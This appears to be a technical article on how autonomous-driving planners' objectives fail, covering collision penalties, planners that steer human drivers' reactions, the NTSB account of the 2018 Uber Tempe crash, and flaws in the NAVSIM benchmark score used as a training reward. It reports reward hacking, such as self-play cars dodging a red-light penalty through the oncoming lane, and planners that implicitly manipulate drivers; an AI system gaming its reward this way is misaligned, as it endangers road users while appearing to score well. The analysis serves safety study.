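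The learning algorithm also has to work out which action caused the crash. A car that enters a blind bend too fast may brake fully for the last half-second before it hits a queue of stopped cars. The mistake was its speed two seconds earlier, but the penalty comes straight after the braking, so early in training the algorithm could learn to associate hard braking with crashing.

More training makes this less of a problem. One model that Sisask and colleagues trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across three CARLA benchmarks. These results were broadly similar to those of Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system they were trying to reproduce. So a penalty that applies only on contact can still teach a car to avoid most crashes.

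The car may learn to avoid triggering a penalty without avoiding the danger the penalty is meant to prevent. Sisask and colleagues penalise the car for crossing a stop line on a red light, but each line covers only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, such as time to collision, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* adds such a measure. Some designers instead penalise near misses, such as a pedestrian entering a safety buffer around the car. Either method gives the car feedback on a dangerous manoeuvre before anyone gets hurt.

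### Leaving the evasive action to someone else

The evasion condition uses the planner's estimate of the risk if the car carries on. If the model predicts that other drivers will brake or make room, that estimate will be low and the car will rely on them to avoid the collision.

Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a human driver. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 60 for giving way. If the model predicts a 99% chance that the human will brake, the expected loss from merging is 10 points, so the car merges. If one driver in ten is actually looking at a phone and won't brake, the expected loss is 100 points and the car should have given way.

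Better prediction would fix that mistake. But the objective is also flawed, because it usually penalises the car's own braking and not the braking the car forces on others. Even with perfect prediction, a car could make the lorry behind it brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a gentle slowdown of its own.

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that deliberately uses other drivers' reactions to the car. Earlier planners predicted where other drivers would go and tried to stay out of their way, which tended to make the cars defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret. A car that always waits for a gap can get stuck behind traffic when a human driver would have merged. Sadigh and colleagues wanted a car that was more efficient and also communicated with other drivers through its movements.

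Their method solves one optimisation problem inside another:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

u_H*(x₀, u_R) ≈ argmax R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

Here x₀ is the current situation, u_R is the car's sequence of actions and u_H is the human's. R_R and R_H are their rewards. The second line gives the human's best response to each plan the car considers. In the first line, the car chooses the plan with the highest reward for itself, given that response. Sadigh and colleagues learned the human's reward from driving data by inverse reinforcement learning.

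A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two plans for the same lane change. When the planner treats the human driver as a moving obstacle, the car merges behind them. When it models the driver's response, the car merges in front, expecting the driver to brake. The planner also produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed, such as blocking two lanes to move a driver into a third, or backing up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that the car could influence real people in the intended ways.

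This approach is riskier when the model of the human is wrong. Suppose the car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling at 15 m/s, and then holds a speed of 10 m/s. If the driver reacts after one second, braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, it takes 5 m/s². After two seconds, the cars have already collided. A planner that wrongly expects the driver to yield can therefore cause a crash, whereas the opposite error usually loses only a few seconds. An objective that counts only collisions in which the car is at fault could miss even this crash, because the driver behind often gets the blame.

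In the equations, the simulated human also has more information than a real driver. It responds to the car's whole planned sequence of actions, but a real driver sees only what the car has done so far and has to guess the rest.

### Later work on influencing drivers

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) addressed part of this problem in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* by having the car test how a driver behaves. It might inch forward at a junction to find out whether the other driver is attentive, and then update its model. The objective rewards the car for reducing its uncertainty about the driver as well as for making progress. Testing drivers this way worked significantly better than watching them passively. Sadigh and colleagues also confirmed that planning with a model of human reactions was more efficient than the older approach of treating people as moving obstacles,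 though they described the older approach as "physically safe".

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applied the idea to traffic flow, using self-driving cars to get human drivers into more efficient arrangements. The paper acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly manipulate a human driver. To keep the problem manageable, the planner models each car's influence on only one human and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. If a car slows to influence the driver behind, the planner therefore ignores the effect on the next driver back, who may also have to brake.

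*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) goes further, with a simulated car that first finds out how fast a human driver wants to go. If the driver prefers a high speed, the car brakes to block them until they change lanes. The model describes drivers by their preferred speed and following distance, so it can't directly represent someone who isn't paying attention. Braking in front of that driver could create an emergency.

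*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) criticises this line of work for making self-driving cars more aggressive, and notes that humans are not perfectly rational. It adds a courtesy term to the car's objective and finds that courtesy also helps explain recorded human driving. This term can add the missing penalty for making others brake, but it can't protect the car from an inattentive driver if the planner still predicts that the driver will react.

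Cars can come to rely on other drivers without an explicit model of human behaviour. In self-play, each car trains with copies of itself that have also learned to avoid crashes, so it may learn that another car will usually make room. Sisask and colleagues found some behaviour consistent with this. Their car sometimes tried to overtake while another vehicle was approaching, and both vehicles braked and then stayed blocked. Three of its 15 vehicle collisions happened while passing in the oncoming lane, and two happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. The random collision penalties should reduce this reliance, since they give some simulated drivers little incentive to avoid crashing.

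*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* makes some cars replay recorded journeys without reacting to anyone, so the learning car has to do the evading itself. These replayed road users can be unrealistic, however, because they don't change course to avoid the learning car. *CaRL* reports a failure in which its car hit non-reactive pedestrians and veered off the road while trying to avoid them. Its simulator ignores collisions when the car is stationary, partly because road users who can't react sometimes make them unavoidable.

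## The 2018 Tempe crash: emergency braking withheld by design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In an emergency, the car's software relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take evasive action. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

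The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software tracked her from then until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

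| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
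| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a typical goal for its class. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the data that would have shown Herzberg walking steadily across the road.

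Classifying her correctly would have helped, but only after a delay. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by measuring a person's movement while continuously classifying them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking in that direction. By 1.2 seconds, she was in the car's path, there was no longer room to steer around her, and preventing the collision would have taken harder braking than the software allowed. The car was then about 22 metres away, based on its recorded speeds.

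The software then withheld braking for a full second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Before it identified the emergency, the software had planned to brake gently for a right turn at the next junction, and that braking caused most of the small drop in speed.

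### Two rules for emergencies

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. At 45 mph, a car braking within these limits takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and needs about 42 metres to stop, compared with about 29 if it could brake at 7 m/s² immediately. The software therefore treated any stationary obstacle it recognised less than 42 metres ahead, or about two seconds away, as an emergency unless the car could steer around it.

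The first rule, which Uber called action suppression, applied as soon as the software detected an emergency. The software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

The second rule applied if the danger remained after that one second and the operator had not taken over. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, confirms that the software would not apply maximum braking solely to make a collision less severe.

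Together, these rules meant that the software would brake hard after the delay only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because a pedestrian had moved or the car had already slowed down. A car that already needs more than the permitted braking to avoid a stationary obstacle will need even more a second later, when it is 20 metres closer.

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It expected the operator to handle real emergencies. However, the software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, so an operator who was looking away had no warning from the car until 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert and the delay as simultaneous, but the NTSB's timeline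 places the alert at the end of the delay.

### How much braking could have helped

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what different rules would have achieved. The estimates below start with the car 22 metres from Herzberg, travelling at 43 mph and already slowing by about 1 m/s². They assume she was still in its path when it reached her.

| Response | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
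| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at 7 m/s² when the one-second delay ends, with no build-up | 37 mph |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 31 mph |
| Brake at once, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
| Brake at once at up to 9 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 13 mph |

Removing only one of the two rules would have made little difference. If Uber had lifted the ban on braking to soften a collision but kept the delay, the brakes would have had 0.2 seconds to work. If it had dropped the delay but kept the ban, the car still would not have braked hard, because braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision.

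The jerk limit mattered almost as much as the rules. If the car had braked at once within Uber's original limits, its kinetic energy at impact would have been about 63% of what it actually was. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 32%.

Braking harder than the software allowed might also have prevented the collision. Stopping short of Herzberg would have taken a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit but below the average of 9 m/s² that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Because brakes take time to build up force, the car would probably still have reached her, but at a much lower speed, and she would have had a little longer to walk clear.

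### Why Volvo's emergency braking was inactive

The XC90 came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so they could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. In Fortune's (2018) report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber gave a different reason, which was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The two explanations are compatible, since conflicting brake commands could make a car behave erratically.

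Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes activated 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the operator did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

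These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

In Volvo's simulation, the brakes activated only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore probably comes from what each system did once it recognised the danger, rather than from better detection.

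### Whether this was misspecification

Engineers wrote Uber's rules and limits by hand, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they came from a learned reward. But the rules still ranked outcomes. When the car could not prevent a collision within its limits, it was designed to slow gradually rather than brake hard, even if hard braking would have made the impact much less severe.

A planner with a fixed collision penalty makes the same choice before an unavoidable crash. But if braking at 8.4 m/s² could prevent the crash, a large enough penalty would have made the planner brake that hard, whereas Uber's limit ruled this out however bad the crash might be.

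In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, the software still misclassified Herzberg but correctly predicted that the car would hit her. The car could physically have braked harder, but the software's rules did not allow it. More accurate sensors would not have changed how the software responded to that prediction. The crash therefore comes close to a clear case of a flawed objective rather than another kind of failure.

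Uber's design has a reasonable defence. The engineers were writing rules for a test car with a trained operator, who could brake as hard as the road allowed. If the operator always reacted in time, withholding automatic braking would do little harm and would prevent some dangerous braking in response to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development.

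But that defence depends on the operator paying attention, and the software applied the same rules whether or not she was. A planner makes the same mistake when it merges because it expects the driver behind to brake. The NTSB concluded that withholding braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities.

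Uber's rules worked as designed, so the Tempe crash is a good example of a misspecified emergency response, but not of a planner that learned the wrong behaviour in training.

### Other causes of the crash

The braking rules affected only the last 1.2 seconds. Before that, the main technical failures were in perception and prediction. The car was about 48 metres from Herzberg 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits. If the software had predicted her path correctly then, it would not have needed to treat the situation as an emergency.

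Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they had encountered people crossing there or on similar roads, and the company trained them to watch for jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk created by its software's inability to handle such crossings.

The operator was also streaming a television programme on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time, including almost all of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

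The company had made this kind of inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails.

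The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

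The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the braking rules. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, criticises the NTSB for leaving out the faults in the automated system and calls the one-second delay "a feature, not a bug". The criticism is fair of that statement, but the report's separate findings do address the software's limitations and its rule against braking to soften a crash.

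### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, after internal and external reviews. By then it had removed action suppression, first shortening the delay and then dropping it. The software could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. The NTSB does not list any change to the 7 m/s² limit.

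After the crash, Uber left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on while its own software was driving. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority when both triggered braking. The prediction software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

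Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after removing the delay. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company had also improved other parts of the software and was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car with the new jerk limit can stop in about 11 metres, so it should rarely need emergency braking. The result does not show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

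Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

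A car that starts braking that early needs to decelerate at only about 2.6 m/s² to stop in time, well below the old emergency threshold. The simulation therefore mainly tested the improvements to perception and prediction. The replay did not test a case in which the software again failed to recognise a pedestrian until the last second or two, when the new emergency rules would matter.

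## Benchmark scores used as training rewards

Uber's engineers wrote their emergency rules for the company's own test cars, but many research planners now share an objective because their developers train them on the score used to grade them on a public benchmark. A flaw in that score can affect every planner trained on it. The resulting problems are unlikely to show up in the benchmark results, which are calculated with the same formula.

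The NAVSIM benchmark tests planners on short scenes from recorded drives. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that 143 teams submitted 463 entries to the first competition. The winners trained a network to predict the components of the benchmark score for many candidate trajectories. They then chose a trajectory by combining those predictions with a measure of how closely each candidate imitated human driving.

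### How a score becomes a reward

Most of these planners first learn to imitate recorded human trajectories and then train further with reinforcement learning. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners before and after this second stage. One of them, Plan-R1, generates four trajectories for a scene and scores each. Training makes trajectories that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely, while a separate penalty keeps the planner close to a fixed reference model. Plan-R1's reward is a variant of the nuPlan score, while two other planners, ReCogDrive and NoRD, use the NAVSIM score.

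Preference optimisation trains a planner on pairs of trajectories, making the better one in each pair more likely. A developer can use the benchmark score to decide which is better. If two trajectories have the same score, the pair provides no training signal, however much the trajectories differ.

Developers can also use the score to choose between finished trajectories. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores candidate trajectories with the benchmark's formula and weights. A method called TOAD also searches for new trajectories with a higher predicted score, without retraining the network.

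### The PDM Score

NAVSIM's PDM Score, in the compact form that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives, is

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for a static object; otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the mapped drivable area; otherwise 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if a collision would follow within a set time at the current speed and heading; otherwise 1 |
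| EP, progress | Distance covered, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover |
| C, comfort | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

The benchmark's score is named after PDM-Closed, which uses this kind of score to choose among its own proposals. PDM-Closed also provides the reference for measuring progress.

Zhu and colleagues give the comfort limit for braking as 4.05 m/s², below the 5 m/s² at which UN Regulation 157 starts to class braking as an emergency manoeuvre. A car whose braking actually reaches 5 m/s² therefore always fails the comfort check. One advantage of the check over a squared penalty is that braking at 9 m/s² loses no more comfort points than braking at 4.1 m/s². Sharp steering can fail the check only through jerk or the rate of turning, because the simulator's motion model always sets lateral acceleration to zero.

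### Four responses to one emergency

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 20 metres ahead. The reference planner passes the pedestrian safely and covers 60 metres in the four seconds that count towards the benchmark score. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car after 14 metres, which is 23% of the reference distance. In the table, both kinds of evasion are assumed to fail the comfort check, but the successful ones are assumed to pass the time-to-collision check.

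| Response | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on into the pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Swerve within the road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Swerve onto a shoulder outside the drivable area | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hard braking gets a positive score, so the formula ranks it above hitting the pedestrian. Its score would still be positive, at 0.10, if it failed the time-to-collision check. If the reference planner also had to stop after 14 metres, braking would count as full progress and score 0.83.

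Swerving onto the shoulder and hitting the pedestrian both score zero, so training on this score does not teach a planner to choose an empty shoulder over hitting a person when those are the only two options left. Swerving within the road scores 0.32 more than stopping, entirely because of progress. The car passes the pedestrian at full speed, and the formula does not account for how much room it leaves at the side. PDM-Closed tends to go around pedestrians at high speed, which is consistent with this ranking.

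If the pedestrian is only 10 metres ahead and the car can't avoid them, braking and carrying on both score zero. This is slightly better than combining a fixed collision penalty with a braking penalty, which scores braking lower than carrying on. But it still doesn't reward the planner for making the impact less severe.

### Hitting a cone

Static objects change the order. If the obstacle is a traffic cone, carrying on into it gives NC a value of 0.5 instead of zero. The simulated car drives on through the cone, since nothing in the scene affects its motion. The benchmark also multiplies the car's progress by 0.5 before comparing it with the reference. If the car fails the time-to-collision check on the way, the score is

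0.5 × (5 × 0 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.19

Hitting the cone therefore scores higher than avoiding it by driving onto the shoulder. For a plastic cone this is probably the right choice, but the same 0.5 applies to other objects the benchmark labels as static, some of which could be much more solid. The 0.5 doesn't apply to a parked car, because the benchmark counts it as a vehicle.

Hard braking still scores higher than hitting the cone, 0.51 to 0.19, if it passes the time-to-collision check. If the car brakes slightly later and fails that check, it scores at most 0.14 even though it stops in time, so hitting the cone scores higher than stopping in front of it. This happens only when the reference planner finds a way past the cone, because otherwise the stopped car loses little or no progress.

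### Collisions that do not count

NAVSIM counts a collision as the car's fault if the car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or touches something with its side while in a junction or across more than one lane. It does not count collisions that happen while the car is stationary, or most impacts from behind.

There is a good reason not to penalise the planner for being hit from behind. The other road users replay their recorded movements, so the driver behind will run into a car that stops sooner than the original human did. Penalising that collision would teach the planner not to brake.

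But the rule also leaves out some evasive action. If the planner's car is keeping its lane on an open road and another car drifts sideways into it, the collision doesn't count, so the planner gains nothing by braking or moving over. If a lorry is close behind, the score cannot favour a gentler stop or a safe lane change over hard braking. The planner can also merge just in front of another vehicle without losing points if that vehicle then hits it from behind.

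*NAVSIM* acknowledges that the fault rule puts little weight on what is behind the car. In its tests, a planner that used only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, against 84.0 for a similar one that also used lidar, a laser sensor. The paper suggests that the rule may partly explain why extra sensors made so little difference.

### Four seconds of recorded traffic

The planner produces one trajectory at the start of each scene, and a simulated controller follows it for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. This can test whether braking or swerving would have kept the car clear of the paths they took, but not how the planner would respond to a cyclist who first becomes visible after one second, because it can't revise its trajectory. The simulation also can't show others reacting to the car, such as a pedestrian stepping back or a driver making room.

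NAVSIM removes scenes in which a car holding its speed and heading scores more than 0.8, because they are too easy. It also removes scenes in which the human driver scored less than 0.8, so that every remaining scene has an acceptable solution and faulty labels do less harm.

The second filter removes many emergencies. A human driver who failed the time-to-collision check could score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so every such scene is removed. A driver who braked hard enough to fail the comfort check could score at most 0.83, and the scene is kept only if the driver made at least 92% of the reference planner's progress. This shows in the standard test set, where human drivers pass the time-to-collision check in 100% of scenes and the comfort check in 99.9%.

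A planner that only holds its speed and heading scores 22% on the scenes left after filtering, against 95% for the human drivers. However, many of these scenes are difficult because the car has to turn, and a planner can practise turning on thousands of them without ever needing to brake at 8 m/s².

### What the extended score adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced NAVSIM's second version. Its extended score multiplies in two more checks, for driving direction and traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping (LK) and replaces the comfort check with two others:

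Extended score = NC × DAC × direction × lights × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

History comfort (HC) applies the old limits to the car's recent and planned motion together. Extended comfort (EC) compares the motion from two successive plans and fails if they differ too much. An emergency stop is likely to fail EC because the plan made just before the hazard appeared did not include the stop.

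In the earlier example, hard braking still scores 0.51. A swerve that stays on the car's own side of the road and returns to its lane within two seconds scores 0.75. A swerve into an empty oncoming lane scores zero if the car travels 6 metres or more there within one second. At 15 m/s, the car covers that distance in only 0.4 seconds. The original score did not account for direction and would have been 0.83 for the same swerve. The new check discourages driving on the wrong side, but it also gives a brief and possibly sensible evasion the same score as a collision.

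Cao and colleagues partly address this with a rule that forgives a failed check when the human driver failed it too. Their example is briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes the same rule, which sets the planner's score on the forgiven check to 1. The Autoware Foundation's software documentation, *epdms metrics*, specifies that the rule applies only where the human scored zero and never to the extended comfort check.

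The rule helps when the recorded driver took evasive action. If that driver swerved onto the shoulder, a planner that does the same can score 0.75 instead of zero. If the driver braked hard enough to fail history comfort, the planner's hard stop scores 0.64 instead of 0.51. But the rule covers every trajectory in the scene, so a car that leaves the road for no reason would also pass. And if the recorded driver hit the pedestrian, the planner could too without failing the collision check. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could hide important failures.

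The second version also tests the planner twice. The first test uses the original scene. The second tests whether the planner can recover from a small error, using computer-generated views from new starting points. These are up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at various distances along the road. The starting points closest to where the planner's own first plan ended count most towards its final score. Other vehicles now slow down for the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths.

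Cao and colleagues remove starting points where the car is already in a collision, off the road or otherwise failing one of the multiplied checks. They also choose motion histories that stay within 1 m/s of the human driver's speed and 1 m/s² of their acceleration. So unless the human was braking hard, the car won't start in the middle of an emergency stop.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage test explained about 80% of the variation in scores from a full interactive simulation, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. This comparison left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended comfort terms. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

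### What happened when planners trained on the score

Zhu and colleagues examined whether higher scores came with better driving. They tested released planners without retraining them, on four main sets of scenes:

- NAVSIM's standard test set, with about 12,000 scenes
- its harder set, with 450 original scenes and 5,462 generated ones
- 288 difficult scenes from a simulator called WorldEngine, in which the planner makes a new plan every half-second
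- nuPlan scenarios lasting 15 seconds

The table shows the main comparisons. In each of the first five rows, the second version of the planner was trained with reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense instead learned to predict reward scores, and TOAD only added a search. Direction compliance does not affect the original PDM Score. The last two columns give the change in PDM Score on WorldEngine.

| Planner | PDM Score, standard set | Direction compliance | Change with a controller | Change with exact playback |
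|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | Not compared | Not compared |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | Not compared | Not compared |
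| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Qwen-Drive's fall in direction compliance and TOAD's gain on the standard set are too small to distinguish from no change. Qwen-Drive's reward also differs from the PDM Score. It gives progress a weight of 6, time to collision 4 and comfort 2, and has an extra term for staying close to the human trajectory.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of the missing direction term by building 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on everything the score measures. In each pair, one trajectory travelled against the direction of traffic, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores differed by only 0.00002. Adding direction as a pass-or-fail check lowered the wrong-way trajectories' scores by about 0.80.

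TOAD's search showed the same gap. On the harder set, the candidate with the highest predicted score gained 0.008 in PDM Score after one round of searching, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's full method, which includes extra penalties, chose trajectories with better compliance. When its target included direction, compliance didn't fall.

The comfort check was pass-or-fail, so it did not measure differences among trajectories that passed. Only 410 of 291,504 evaluations on the standard set failed it. On the harder set, DiffusionDrive's second version had several trajectories tied for the best score in 274 of 450 scenes, with an average of about 147 tied out of 800. The tied trajectories' peak lateral acceleration ranged from about 1 to 6.3 m/s². Replacing the check with three different continuous comfort scores did not change which version scored best.

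The controller also obscured some differences. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak acceleration in the simulated car's forward motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Smoothing an erratic plan is useful in ordinary driving, but it could be dangerous in an emergency if the controller also softens the braking the car needs.

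On the extended two-stage test, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive stayed on the road more often after training, but their successive plans became much less consistent. Qwen-Drive's pass rate for extended comfort fell from 81% to 34% on the original scenes. Neither planner's combined score clearly changed. NoRD improved on every reported measure and gained 0.079 overall, so training on a flawed score doesn't always make the unmeasured behaviour worse. NoRD started from a much lower score, though, and had more room to improve.

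Most seriously, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on how the simulator carried out a plan. With a controller and a simple vehicle model, all five planners tested this way improved after reinforcement learning. With exact playback, which moves the car directly to the planned position, both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did much worse. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road, out of 288, rose from 26 to 111 with exact playback but fell from 66 to 27 with the controller.

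In an earlier playback test of Qwen-Drive after reinforcement learning, about 83% of plans included a slowdown in the second half-second. But the planner kept replacing the planned slowdown with a higher speed, and in 196 of 287 scenes it did so at every update. In one scene the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. A benchmark that scores one plan at a time can therefore give credit for braking that the car would never carry out.

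Zhu and colleagues did not establish which feature of training caused these reversals, and they did not test evasive manoeuvres separately. The WorldEngine comparison used scenes chosen because another planner had failed on them. The results show that a gain in score can depend on the simulator, but they do not show that reward training made these planners fail to brake in an emergency.

### A red light avoided through the oncoming lane

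Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Some cars that Sisask and colleagues trained through self-play did this by using the oncoming lane to get around a red light. The researchers wrote the reward by hand rather than using a benchmark score.

Sisask and colleagues attribute the other red-light violations, about 84% of those they inspected, to a difference between their training reward and the CARLA test. The reward penalised a car only while it was touching a red stop line. The test also penalised a car that had crossed the line but had not fully entered the junction when the light changed.

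The reward only weakly discourages driving the wrong way. At the highest settings, crossing a red line subtracts 1 point, and facing against the lane subtracts about 0.025 points per step. If the reward measures the car's angle to the lane it is in, the car can face oncoming traffic for four seconds before it loses as many points as it would for crossing a red line.

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses. They also note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations with what they believe was a very similar reward. This suggests that not every car trained with the loophole will learn to exploit it.

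### How well the defence of these scores holds up

The case for training on a benchmark score is that the score is simple, allows fair comparisons and doesn't let comfort outweigh safety. A developer can see which check a planner failed. The weights also seem to matter little for ranking planners, since *NAVSIM* reports that the top three competition entries kept their places when all the weights were equal. *BLUE* (2026) says that the test is repeatable, works at scale and reflects real driving quality better than distance from a human trajectory alone, although it leaves out long interactions and errors that build up over time.

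The training results support part of this. Reinforcement learning raised the share of the harder set's original scenes in which the smaller ReCogDrive stayed on the road from 83% to 91%, and raised NoRD's share from 65% to 84%. Optimising the score therefore produced large improvements in staying on the road, which matters for safety.

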